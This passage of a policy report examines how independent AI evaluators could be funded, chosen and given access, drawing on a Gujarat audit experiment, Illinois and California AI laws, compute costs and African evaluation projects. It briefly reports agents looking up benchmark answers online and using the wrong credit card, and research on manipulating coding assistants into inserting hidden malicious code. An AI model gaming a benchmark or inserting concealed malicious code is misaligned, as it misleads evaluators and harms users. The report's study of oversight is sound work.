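Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, which is good evidence that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

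The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants received them all together. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks. The plants presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to read the reports and punish serious violations, but officials in Illinois would see only what the developer had left in.

Pollution is also much easier to measure than AI risk. A second engineer can sample the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model might deceive its developer, so a regulator could not easily pay evaluators for accuracy. But the regulator could test evaluators on models with known hidden flaws, as researchers do in auditing games. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into routine work where possible, so that evaluators don't know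 when they are being tested.

Regulators would also have to back-check AI audits more often. If a regulator back-checks one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies five reports has a 67% chance of having at least one checked, but an auditor with a single AI client has only a 20% chance each year. Few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, so the state could back-check a much larger share of audits, perhaps all of them, if it had the staff and access.

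The Gujarat experiment shows how badly a compulsory audit market can work when clients choose the auditors and nobody checks the results. Illinois is about to create a market in which clients choose the auditors, and its law does not provide for back-checks. The experiment doesn't show that AI evaluators are lying. Evaluators like METR care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors seem to have, and they have published unwelcome findings about companies that gave them access.

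### A pooled fund for evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose that legislators require AI companies to pay into a common fund, with fees on a sliding scale. A fund administrator would choose and pay the IVO for each assessment, so that companies would fund assessments without controlling them. A designation body would decide which organisations qualified as IVOs and review samples of their work.

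The proposal borrows from existing systems in which an industry pays for oversight without choosing the official who does the work. American public companies pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that support the government's review of new medicines. Kalkar and colleagues also consider the trust that Meta set up for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the removal of posts. Meta initially contributed $130 million, but the board still depends on the company to top up the trust, so the proposal makes contributions compulsory.

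IVOs would bid for work by submitting evaluation plans. The administrator would reject any plan that lacked the necessary expertise or security before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualified, it would rotate assignments or hold a competition. A company could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement. IVOs would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, and would not earn more by finding more faults.

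| | Gujarat's usual system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois SB 315 | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A lottery | The developer | The fund administrator |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The developer | A pool of compulsory company fees |
| What can affect pay? | The plant's satisfaction | Accuracy, in the second year | Anything except the results | Completing the approved plan |
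| Who checks the auditor's work? | Rarely anyone | Independent engineers | Nobody has to | The designation body |

The plan does not copy Gujarat's lottery, because an expert in cyberattacks may know nothing about classroom tutoring software. That is sensible, but the administrator's discretion would give companies a reason to lobby its staff. A lottery among qualified IVOs would reduce that risk when there were enough of them. The administrator would also sit inside the designation body, though with separate governance, so pressure on one could affect the other.

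Two parts of the fund could help parties with fewer resources. One would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. The other would make grants for training, shared methods and new IVOs. A small university group could use a grant to qualify for work it could not otherwise bid for. An affected community could not demand an assessment, but a credible complaint could prompt the designation body to review an assessment an IVO had already done.

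All four people who wrote the proposal belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in how evaluators get paid. Nobody has tried their system on AI, and most of the bodies it relies on do not exist. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction, since it will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. The state could extend the fee to cover audits and choose the auditors itself.

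### xAI's challenge to California

The most relevant court challenge to a disclosure law so far is *xAI v. Bonta*, which concerns an earlier California law, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, that law has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The law has no exception for trade secrets.

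Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late December 2025. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. It also argued that the details of its datasets are trade secrets, and that making it publish them would take its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. Finally, it claimed that the law is too vague for a company to know how much it must disclose.

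In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California refused to suspend the law while the case continued. On the property claim, he found that xAI had spoken about trade secrets mostly in general terms and had not shown, for example, that it used datasets its competitors lacked or cleaned its datasets in an unusual way. On speech, he reasoned that the law requires information about a product and does not make the company express an opinion about its data. He also thought some customers could use the information to judge a model.

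The ruling concerned only whether xAI was likely to win, so it did not settle whether the law is constitutional. A company might fix the weakness in the property claim by showing a judge in confidence exactly which secret a summary would reveal. The speech claim depends more on how courts classify the disclosure. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, but much stricter with laws that make it take a position on a disputed subject.

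An appeal from Bernal's order goes to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two of its 2024 decisions on compelled reports give xAI some support. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation, finding that it forced them to reveal their views on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court objected to a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Those reports went to the state, not the public, so confidentiality does not always avoid a speech problem.

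California can answer that a dataset's source and collection dates are facts, unlike a definition of extremism. That seems a strong reply for AB 2013, but it would be weaker for a law that made a developer publish its opinion on how likely its model was to cause a catastrophe.

### Publication, inspection and access for critics

The Supreme Court's main decision on trade secrets and disclosure is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose the data and use them in assessing competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment and can lose their value once others learn them. But whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what it had promised when the company submitted the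 data.

From 1972 to 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the law stated in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data. A company that submitted data on those terms in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide could not claim a taking when the agency followed them. The Court also declined to block the disclosures, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

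Later decisions make it doubtful that a state can demand any secret as long as it gives notice. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can make growers give up part of their crop. A developer could argue that selling a chatbot is more like selling raisins than registering a dangerous pesticide. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each tobacco brand, because the manufacturers would have lost their trade secrets.

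Compelled publication therefore raises speech and property questions. Illinois avoids most of the property problem by letting developers redact trade secrets. The speech problem is unusual because Illinois requires a developer to post an auditor's criticism on its own website. A court might accept the criticism as factual information about a product, but the developer could object to hosting an auditor's opinions. The state could reduce the risk by publishing the report itself.

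Confidential inspection is easier to defend against a property claim, because a secret remains valuable to its owner if the inspector keeps it. But it also raises an issue under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker's review of a demand for guest records before they can be punished for refusing. A law on AI inspections could offer the same kind of review, with a short deadline so that developers couldn't use it to delay urgent investigations.

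Access for private critics is the least tested of the three, and *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) could be a serious obstacle. California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this took the owners' right to keep people out, so the state had to pay compensation. A developer might argue that a law letting outsiders examine its weights does the same. But a model isn't land, and a critic who tests it remotely doesn't occupy anything, so a court might not extend the rule.

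The type of access would matter too. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed California to protect people who collected signatures in a privately owned shopping centre. In *Cedar Point*, the Court distinguished that case because the shopping centre was open to the public and the farms were not. By analogy, a safe harbour for researchers who test a public chatbot should be easier to defend than a right to inspect an unreleased model.

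To give critics deeper access, legislators could make their role more like an inspector's. A regulator could appoint a critic for a defined investigation, require tests to take place in a secure facility, and punish anyone who revealed a trade secret. Under *Cedar Point*, the government may still require health and safety inspections as a condition of some permits, though a court would have to decide whether that covers an outsider working for a regulator. The state could also offer compensation, since the Fifth Amendment allows it to take property for public use if it pays a fair price.

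## Public compute, developer credits and the African evaluation projects

A government that gives evaluators computing power avoids most of the constitutional problems of an access mandate, because it doesn't force a developer to open or publish anything. It still has to decide how much compute to provide and to whom. That depends on the cost of a test, which varies enormously.

### What it costs to test an agent

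*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, the 3,000 runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure would cost about $5,500, which many university groups could afford.

But $5,500 pays for testing one model on one kind of task. The leaderboard averaged about 268 runs per model-benchmark pair, which gives only a 24% chance of seeing such a failure in any one pair. Running all 81 pairs 3,000 times each would have cost about $447,000.

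Harder tasks cost much more. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of routine construction-finance work, costs about $57 for 200 runs at the list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute let agents use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking task, at an average cost of about $10 a run, according to its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. For *AutoformBench* (2026), Arnal, Rammal and colleagues spent $125,606 on 3,069 runs, asking nine models to write computer-checked proofs of advanced theorems. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that it costs about $9,500 to test one agent on PaperBench, where the agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch.

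| Task | Cost per run | Cost of 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Construction finance, with Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.29 | $860 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard average | $1.84 | $5,500 |
| AISI's hacking tasks | $10 | $30,000 |
| Computer-checked proofs | $41 | $123,000 |
| Reproducing a research paper | $475 | $1.4 million |

The cost of an evaluation depends as much on the model as on the task. Ndzomga (2026) reports in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that one software task on the leaderboard cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and the software around it. A company choosing a product can take that cost into account, but a critic has to test the model in dispute even if doing so is expensive.

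Evaluators also need repeated trials to measure how reliable an agent is. On one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when agents had to succeed eight times in a row. Hugging Face calculates that eight repeats of the whole leaderboard would cost about $320,000. Some tests need fewer repeats. When Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on 72 of their problems, each model got the same result every time on 69 of them.

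An evaluator with little money may also underestimate how capable, and so how dangerous, a model is. Most tests stop an agent after a set number of tokens to keep costs down, and this cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate of the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours of skilled human work to about 14 hours.

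On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget, so the Mount Sinai group would probably have gained little from a larger one. A group studying cyberattacks, however, could badly underestimate the risk without a larger budget.

### Falling prices and shared results

Some of these costs should fall quickly. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, says that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year. At the slowest rate, a $5,500 test would cost about $610 after one year. Cottier is unsure whether prices will keep falling this fast, and expects that testing new abilities thoroughly and promptly may cost millions of dollars a year.

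Falling AI prices don't remove critics' need for funding, for two reasons. First, the price of a given score can fall because a newer, cheaper model has matched it, which doesn't make the original model any cheaper to test. Second, by the time an ability is cheap to evaluate, it is also cheap to use, so critics who want to influence a release need money earlier, when prices are highest.

Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and barely changed the agents' ranking. This method works well for leaderboards but poorly for finding rare failures, because it discards the tasks that agents almost always complete, where a failure would be most surprising.

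Evaluators can also share results. According to the Hugging Face article, developers, academics, auditors and journalists each pay to run much the same tests. It recommends publishing full records in a common format, which its own project provides. Kapoor and colleagues released theirs, which total 2.5 billion tokens. An AI-assisted search of the records found agents looking up the answers to a benchmark online and using the wrong credit card to book flights. *Messier* (2026) describes spending about $10,000 on results for other researchers to reuse, partly because rising costs widen the gap between rich and poor groups. Anyone can search such records for almost nothing, but they will find only the failures that occurred in someone else's tests.

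### Who supplies the compute

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. It was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. NSF will pay the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre for NAIRR (Bruch, 2026).

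California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing, estimates NAIRR's capacity at about 5,000 NVIDIA H100 processors and considers this too small for the country's needs. Renting that many for a year at $2.50 an hour each, the rate Hugging Face uses, would cost about $110 million.

Evaluators qualify for NAIRR, since NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* lists testing and evaluating AI systems among the research aims the program supports. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* says that applicants who apply by the 15th of the month get a decision by the end of that month, far faster than the procedure for platform data in Europe. Awards last 12 months.

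NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team in Louisiana that used the processors to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Another project will let American researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

Processors alone are enough for this kind of work only when a model's weights are published. For closed models, NAIRR passes on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). These credits pay for queries through the companies' ordinary interfaces, so they provide only black-box access.

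California's equivalent, CalCompute, has no processors yet. SB 53, a 2025 state law on advanced AI, calls for a consortium to plan it. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, according to CalMatters, and the consortium will then dissolve. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the consortium depended on legislators setting aside money. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, gives preference to the University of California as host and lists wider access to computing among CalCompute's purposes. California Compute's *Coalition Research* says the plan must also recommend sources of funding and a way to decide which users and projects qualify. The consortium could still reserve a share of CalCompute for evaluators whom no developer has chosen.

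Britain's AI Research Resource is a £300 million programme for researchers based in the United Kingdom. Like NAIRR's processors, its machines can run closed models only if a developer supplies the weights.

Developers and cloud companies also give researchers free credits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) compared the published terms of programmes that African evaluators had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to reapply, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how long its awards last. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish, so applicants cannot tell whether an unwelcome result would cause trouble.

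| | NAIRR | CalCompute | UK AI Research Resource | Developers' credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 5,000 H100 processors | Undecided | £300 million | Varies by award |
| Who can apply? | US-based researchers and educators, and some small firms | Undecided | UK-based researchers | Researchers the company accepts, including some in Africa |
| Who can withdraw it? | The US government, or a company for its own contribution | The state | The UK government | The company |
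| Does evaluation qualify? | Yes | Undecided | Unclear | Yes, in several programmes |
| Can it run closed models? | Only through companies' credits | Only with a developer's help | Only with a developer's help | Yes, but with black-box access |

Developer credits are the easiest way to test the models that critics most often want to test, but the company being tested can withdraw them more easily than any other kind of support.

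### Public money and private suppliers

Critics object that many public compute programmes depend on the same large companies. When NAIRR began, NSF (2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among its partners. These companies contribute services that the government would otherwise have to buy, and they can withdraw them. Introductory slides from NAIRR Pilot list the cloud services of Amazon, Google and NVIDIA under the heading "On Pause". California Compute notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the cloud market, so a public body that rents processors may well rent them from a company that also develops AI.

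Free credits, like voluntary access, give researchers a reason to stay on good terms with the company that supplies them. A public programme could reduce that pressure by choosing who receives the credits. An evaluator who got OpenAI credits from a government panel would have less reason to please OpenAI than one who had to ask the company each year. This works only if the company cannot veto the panel's choices or close an evaluator's account because of their findings.

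A government could escape the dependence by building its own system, but Lockwood argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that this might be wasteful. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and was responding to a 2024 Vanderbilt University report that wanted the US government to build its own AI systems, from data centres to applications. Lockwood sees staffing as the main obstacle, because people who can run such systems earn far more in industry and the government can't easily persuade them to accept less for the sake of a mission. Government also moves more slowly than industry and would spend most of the money duplicating existing infrastructure. Lockwood points out that NSF and the Department of Energy have built national supercomputers for decades by working with private contractors.

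Lockwood has a professional interest in private infrastructure, but the staffing argument is hard to dismiss. Much of the critique concerns a project far larger than evaluators need. It also doesn't address independence, since the partnerships Lockwood praises create the dependence that worries critics.

For evaluators of closed models, buying access is probably better than building data centres or accepting donations. A public fund could pay developers' normal prices and let evaluators choose which companies to test. NAIRR's operations centre alone, which does useful work for all kinds of science, will cost $7 million a year. The same amount would pay for nearly 1,300 tests of 3,000 runs at the leaderboard's average price, so a fund for evaluators could be small by the standards of public computing. Developers could still refuse to sell to an evaluator, so the fund would work best alongside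 a safe harbour.

### Twelve African projects

The American and British programmes do not reach research groups in Kampala or Nairobi. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. They also point out that companies charge in dollars, which makes costs unpredictable when local currencies fluctuate, and that useful output costs more in languages with little training data.

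African evaluators have worked around this with grants, developers' credits and foreign partners. Adan and colleagues examined how much control each arrangement gave them, using four dimensions:

- Power is divided into two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the compute, data, funding and model access that the test relies on.
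- Access covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources, such as who is eligible, how long they last and whether they can be renewed.
- Adequacy concerns whether the resources are sufficient for a rigorous test, and whether the test suits the place where people will use the system.
- Independence is the evaluators' ability to choose a target, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

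Researchers searched academic databases, reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Of more than 200 sources, they examined 47 closely and selected 12 projects. Three researchers independently coded every project using public documents, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They used descriptive categories instead of numerical scores because they thought numbers would imply more precision than the evidence allowed.

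The projects fell into three patterns.

| Pattern | Who designed the evaluation? | Who controlled the resources? | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African input | Outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | African teams | Outsiders, or the project ran no models | 5 |
| Constrained independence | African teams | African teams, at least partly | 3 |

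A Spanish study of fetal ultrasound is an example of extractive collaboration. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona designed the model and did all the analysis. Ten people from African institutions are listed as authors but credited only with collecting images. The model ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a compute grant to the African hospitals would have changed little. They lacked a role in the design and the staff to carry out the analysis.

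Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, depended on the companies whose models it evaluated. The African research community Masakhane designed the test and had people translate the questions. The team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their public interfaces, using free credits from OpenAI, and several of the authors worked for OpenAI. The team published its results independently, but it could see only the models' answers, and the companies could end its access. Another project, IrokoBench, needed five separate short-term sources of support to test models in 17 languages.

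Two projects ran no models. In one, Kenyan researchers criticised OpenAI's HealthBench for relying on expert opinion rather than stronger evidence, neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. They would, however, need compute to show that their proposed alternative gives different results.

Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African project, were the most independent. Sunbird studied how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours of processor time, worth roughly $50 at Hugging Face's rate. SAfriSenti had no outside funding and used university computers and paid cloud services to study sentiment in more than 115,000 tweets. The third project, Lelapa AI, relied on free Microsoft credits, and the researchers rated its independence as only partial.

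Sunbird and SAfriSenti could run the models they studied without permission from a large developer, and independence in these projects did not depend on the amount of compute. They show that a small group can control its own research cheaply, but not that it can do so when testing a closed model, which is the harder problem for most critics.

Adan and colleagues' definitions also affect their results. They define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, which requires infrastructure, and they acknowledge that this partly builds in the connection between independence and infrastructure. They also said they would treat company credits as giving an evaluator partial control. They did so for Lelapa, but classed the resources of AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also relied on credits, as wholly external. Classing both as partial would have moved the two projects from dependent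 innovation to constrained independence. The projects' independence ratings could have stayed the same, so the main finding, that no African team that controlled only the design had more than partial independence, would still hold.

### Kenya in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues then checked whether these patterns were unique to Africa. They coded the roles of ten government bodies in three joint tests that an international network of AI safety institutes ran between November 2024 and July 2025. Most of the network's members are from rich countries, and Kenya is the only African member.

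Kenya's role grew over time. In the second test, its staff labelled the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore ran all the tests on its own platform and built the scoring tools. In the third test, which examined agents, Kenya also designed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and no document shows Kenya running a model in any of the three tests. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed substantially to the design of the third test without leading it, and all three ran models.

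The division of work may have affected quality. Automated scorers in the third test disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had no control over the scoring tools. The records do not show whether giving them control would have prevented the mistakes.

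The same records show no model runs by Canada either, so poverty alone cannot explain Kenya's position. Both countries may have chosen to concentrate on translation and analysis. The study's main weakness is its reliance on documents. Reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's, the first report named only its three leaders, and private contracts remain secret. When Adan and colleagues write that no model runs were recorded, they mean only that the reports do not mention any. They plan to interview participants. Two of the joint tests are also among the 12 African projects, so the comparison is not a fully independent check on the African findings.

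Adan and colleagues conclude that more resources on the same terms would not close what they call the "control gap". The second test partly supports this view. Singapore used two models with published weights and a little over 6,000 prompts, about 600 in each of ten languages. Kenya could have repeated the Kiswahili part cheaply and without a developer's permission, but it would have needed the right to reuse the prompts and scoring tools, and no such right appears in the records. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tools it helped to build.

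### What compute buys when someone else is in control

When a developer controls the model, more compute lets an evaluator ask it more questions. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that asking more questions is most of what an evaluator needs to measure a fairness gap, but hardly helps to detect substituted answers. More credits also don't remove the risk of losing an account, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies still apply to researchers who receive free credits.

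When someone else controls the method, extra runs can make a result more precise without correcting the method's errors. Suppose an automated scorer wrongly passes 15% of harmful answers in Kiswahili. Increasing the number of runs from 600 to 6,000 would reduce the random error by about two-thirds, but the scorer would still pass 15% of them. Kenya would do better to spend the money on people who can check the answers and correct the scorer.

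Control over renewal matters most after a critic has published findings. OpenAI responded to one study of its medical advice by saying it had since fixed some of the problems, and a group whose credits had expired could not have checked this. Repeating a $5,500 test on four new models a year would cost $66,000 over three years. A guaranteed grant of that size would be more useful to a critic checking whether a fault remains than a much larger supply of credits that expires after the first study.

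## Paid objectors and rights of reply: earlier laws that secured a hearing

Even a critic with access to a model and the money to test it may find that nobody has to consider the results. OpenAI answered the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health through a spokesperson, and no official had to decide who was right. Legislators have tried two remedies for this problem in other fields. One is to pay people who raise objections in regulatory cases, where officials must decide based on the evidence. The other is a right of reply, which requires a newspaper or broadcaster to carry an answer from someone it has criticised.

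### California's payments to objectors in utility cases

A Californian electricity company that wants to raise its prices must apply to the California Public Utilities Commission, which holds hearings. The company has lawyers, engineers and a great deal at stake, while each household may lose only a few dollars a month. Since 1981, the commission has compensated outsiders, known as intervenors, for taking part on customers' behalf.

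The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013), an audit of the programme, sets out who qualifies. An intervenor must be a customer of the utility, a representative authorised by customers, or a group whose founding documents authorise it to represent households or small businesses. It must also show financial hardship, which a group can do by showing that each member has little to gain compared with the cost of taking part. One group met this requirement in 2010 by comparing an average household bill with the roughly $150,000 it expected to spend on the case.

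The California Public Utilities Commission pays only for a "substantial contribution". Its *Requirements for an Award of Compensation* defines this as having "substantially assisted the commission in the making of its order or decision" because the commission adopted at least some of the intervenor's facts, legal arguments or recommendations. The commission interprets this generously. It once credited a group with a contribution on an issue even though it had rejected the group's argument, because the group's point of view had enriched its deliberations. But in a review that began in 1997, the commission refused to pay for good faith alone, because it thought paying for it would make the standard meaningless. An appeals court cancelled one award because helping with an interim order did not by itself justify paying for work on the whole case, according to Justia's summary of *New Cingular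 Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018).

The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers. When a case affects many companies, a common fund can pay instead, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Requirements for Awards of Compensation*.

From 2008 to 2012, the commission awarded $25.5 million on 337 claims. Ten groups received 84% of the money, and one of them, The Utility Reform Network, received about half. Experience seems to help, since the top ten recovered 88% of what they claimed and everyone else recovered 67%. The auditor examined 20 awards and found that staff had cut them by $788,000, or 13%. Only $131,000 of the cuts were for lack of a substantial contribution, and staff cut more for high hourly rates and excessive hours. The merit test therefore cost these claimants little, though it may have discouraged weaker claims.

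The programme's worst feature is the wait for payment. Intervenors can claim only after the final decision, and the commission then has 75 days to rule. It met that deadline for 20 of 336 claims and was more than six months late on 101. One group learned only after its case had ended that it didn't count as a customer, and got nothing for more than $45,000 of work. In the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses*, the commission blames the delays on staff shortages. Long waits still occur. In September 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to Green Power Institute for Substantial Contribution* awarded $105,599.80 of the $212,935 claimed, on an application filed 32 months earlier. Unlike a large organisation, a group with two employees probably can't survive such a delay.

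There is some evidence that intervenors change decisions. The commission credited one with saving customers an estimated $354 million in a case about a utility's prices, and paid it $784,000. It credited another with about $130 million and paid it $586,000. The commission was judging its own decisions, and nobody can observe what it would have decided otherwise. Its separate office of customer advocates, which had 137 posts in 2012, might also have made some of the same points. But even if the first intervenor caused only 1% of the estimated saving, customers gained more than four times what they paid the intervenor.

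Funding intervenors works because of the rules of the proceeding. Intervenors can demand records from the utility and question its witnesses, and state law requires the commission to make findings on every material issue. The utility can't raise its prices until the commission decides, so it has a strong reason to answer the intervenors.

### The Federal Trade Commission's "kept critics"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, received a similar power in 1975 without asking for it. The Magnuson–Moss Act confirmed that the FTC could write rules for whole industries and allowed it to pay people to take part in the rulemaking. *Kept Critics* (1981), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that House and Senate negotiators added the payments late, without hearings or a floor debate.

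Applicants had to be unable to afford to take part, and had to represent an interest that the FTC needed to hear to decide fairly and that would otherwise not be adequately represented. Taxpayers funded the programme, and the FTC could pay participants in advance. By June 1979, it had committed about $1.9 million to 64 participants in 18 rule-making cases, according to the Comptroller General of the United States' *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* (1979). The FTC had no specific test of financial need, but its auditors found little misspending, disallowing about 3% of the payments they checked.

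The fullest study, *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings* by the law professor Barry Boyer, found that about 65% of the money went to eight groups. One of them, a local consumer committee, had an annual budget of about $2,000 before it was approved for roughly $200,000 across six cases. It hired outside lawyers, and Boyer thought such groups risked becoming little more than a conduit for the money. But the FTC had few applicants to choose from, because there were probably fewer than a hundred private consumer groups in the country. Two regular recipients told Boyer they would not take part again, partly because the cases had disrupted their other work.

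Paying for lawyers changed the hearings more than paying for witnesses did. In Boyer's survey, all nine experts hired by consumer groups supported the proposed rules, as did 45 of the 48 the FTC paid directly, so the groups' witnesses mostly added to the side that already had more experts. But the groups' lawyers were often more experienced than the FTC's own and asked questions its staff had missed. They also had time to master the enormous records on which the final arguments depended.

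When the FTC proposed removing bans on advertising eyeglass prices, a group it was funding raised a serious doubt about the proposal. That group studied Arizona, where such advertising was already legal, found almost none of it and no narrowing of prices, and warned that the rule might achieve little. Another funded group surveyed consumers and found that truthful advertisements could help them choose. A third attacked the Arizona study in cross-examination. All three eventually supported the rule.

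The eligibility rules also excluded some useful evidence. University researchers offered to analyse the nutritional value of foods for a case on food advertising. Their proposal was apparently good and relevant, but the FTC turned it down because the researchers did not represent an interest.

Boyer concluded that nobody could tell whether the payments had changed the final rules. Only one of the seven rules he studied closely had reached a final decision when he finished collecting data, and several participants often made the same argument. The commissioners he interviewed were mostly enthusiastic about the programme. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure and had funded his study, judged that the FTC was running it faithfully and efficiently.

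Congress took a less favourable view of the programme. Businesses objected that the FTC was giving public money to groups that wanted more regulation, and a senator called the recipients "kept critics". The accusation was plausible partly because the bureau that proposed the rules had at first also chosen whom to fund. In 1980, Congress limited each participant to $75,000 per case and $50,000 per year, and reserved a quarter of the money for small businesses. Support for such programmes then faded across the government. Tobias, in *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation*, counts 14 federal agencies that had tried them. The *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994* repealed the FTC's power to pay participants.

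### Ontario's payments in advance

Ontario tried to solve the problem of timing by having a panel decide before the hearing which objectors to fund. Its Intervenor Funding Project Act took effect in April 1989 and covered hearings on energy and the environment. The company or public body proposing the project had to pay the chosen objectors.

Valiante and Bogart (1993), in *Helping "Concerned Volunteers Working out of Their Kitchens"*, describe the criteria for an award. Applicants had to raise an issue that affected a significant part of the public, show a record of concern about it, lack enough money of their own and have tried to raise some elsewhere. They also had to submit a plan for spending the award and try to join forces with similar groups. The act set lawyers' pay at the legal aid rate.

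The law was meant to help affected people, but it paid for their lawyers' travel and not their own. This was a serious problem for Indigenous communities spread across a large province. The Environmental Assessment Board sometimes got around it by treating elders as expert consultants.

In three years, panels awarded 25 million Canadian dollars to 71 applicants. Of that, $23 million went to applicants in one hearing, on the long-term plans of the public utility Ontario Hydro. The average award in other hearings was about $50,000. Ontario Hydro spent nearly two years presenting its evidence and changed its plan significantly. It withdrew the plan in January 1993, so the objectors never got a ruling, although they had received the money in time to use it.

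Valiante and Bogart's official review of the act found that it had increased the number and quality of interventions. They saw little evidence for complaints that it mainly enriched lawyers or greatly prolonged hearings. Their findings do not establish that the act changed the boards' decisions. In November 1995, a member of Canada's House of Commons cited the act in support of a federal bill, according to openparliament.ca (1995). Ontario repealed the act on 1 April 1996, according to the consolidated text of the *Intervenor Funding Project Act* (1990). The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Environmental rights now* blames the repeal on the austerity policies of a new Conservative government.

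| | California | FTC | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since 1981 | 1975 to 1994 | 1989 to 1996 |
| Who pays | The utility, then its customers | Taxpayers | Whoever proposes the project |
| When | After the decision | In advance where necessary | Before the hearing |
| Main test | A substantial contribution to the decision | An interest the FTC needs to hear | A public interest without enough money |
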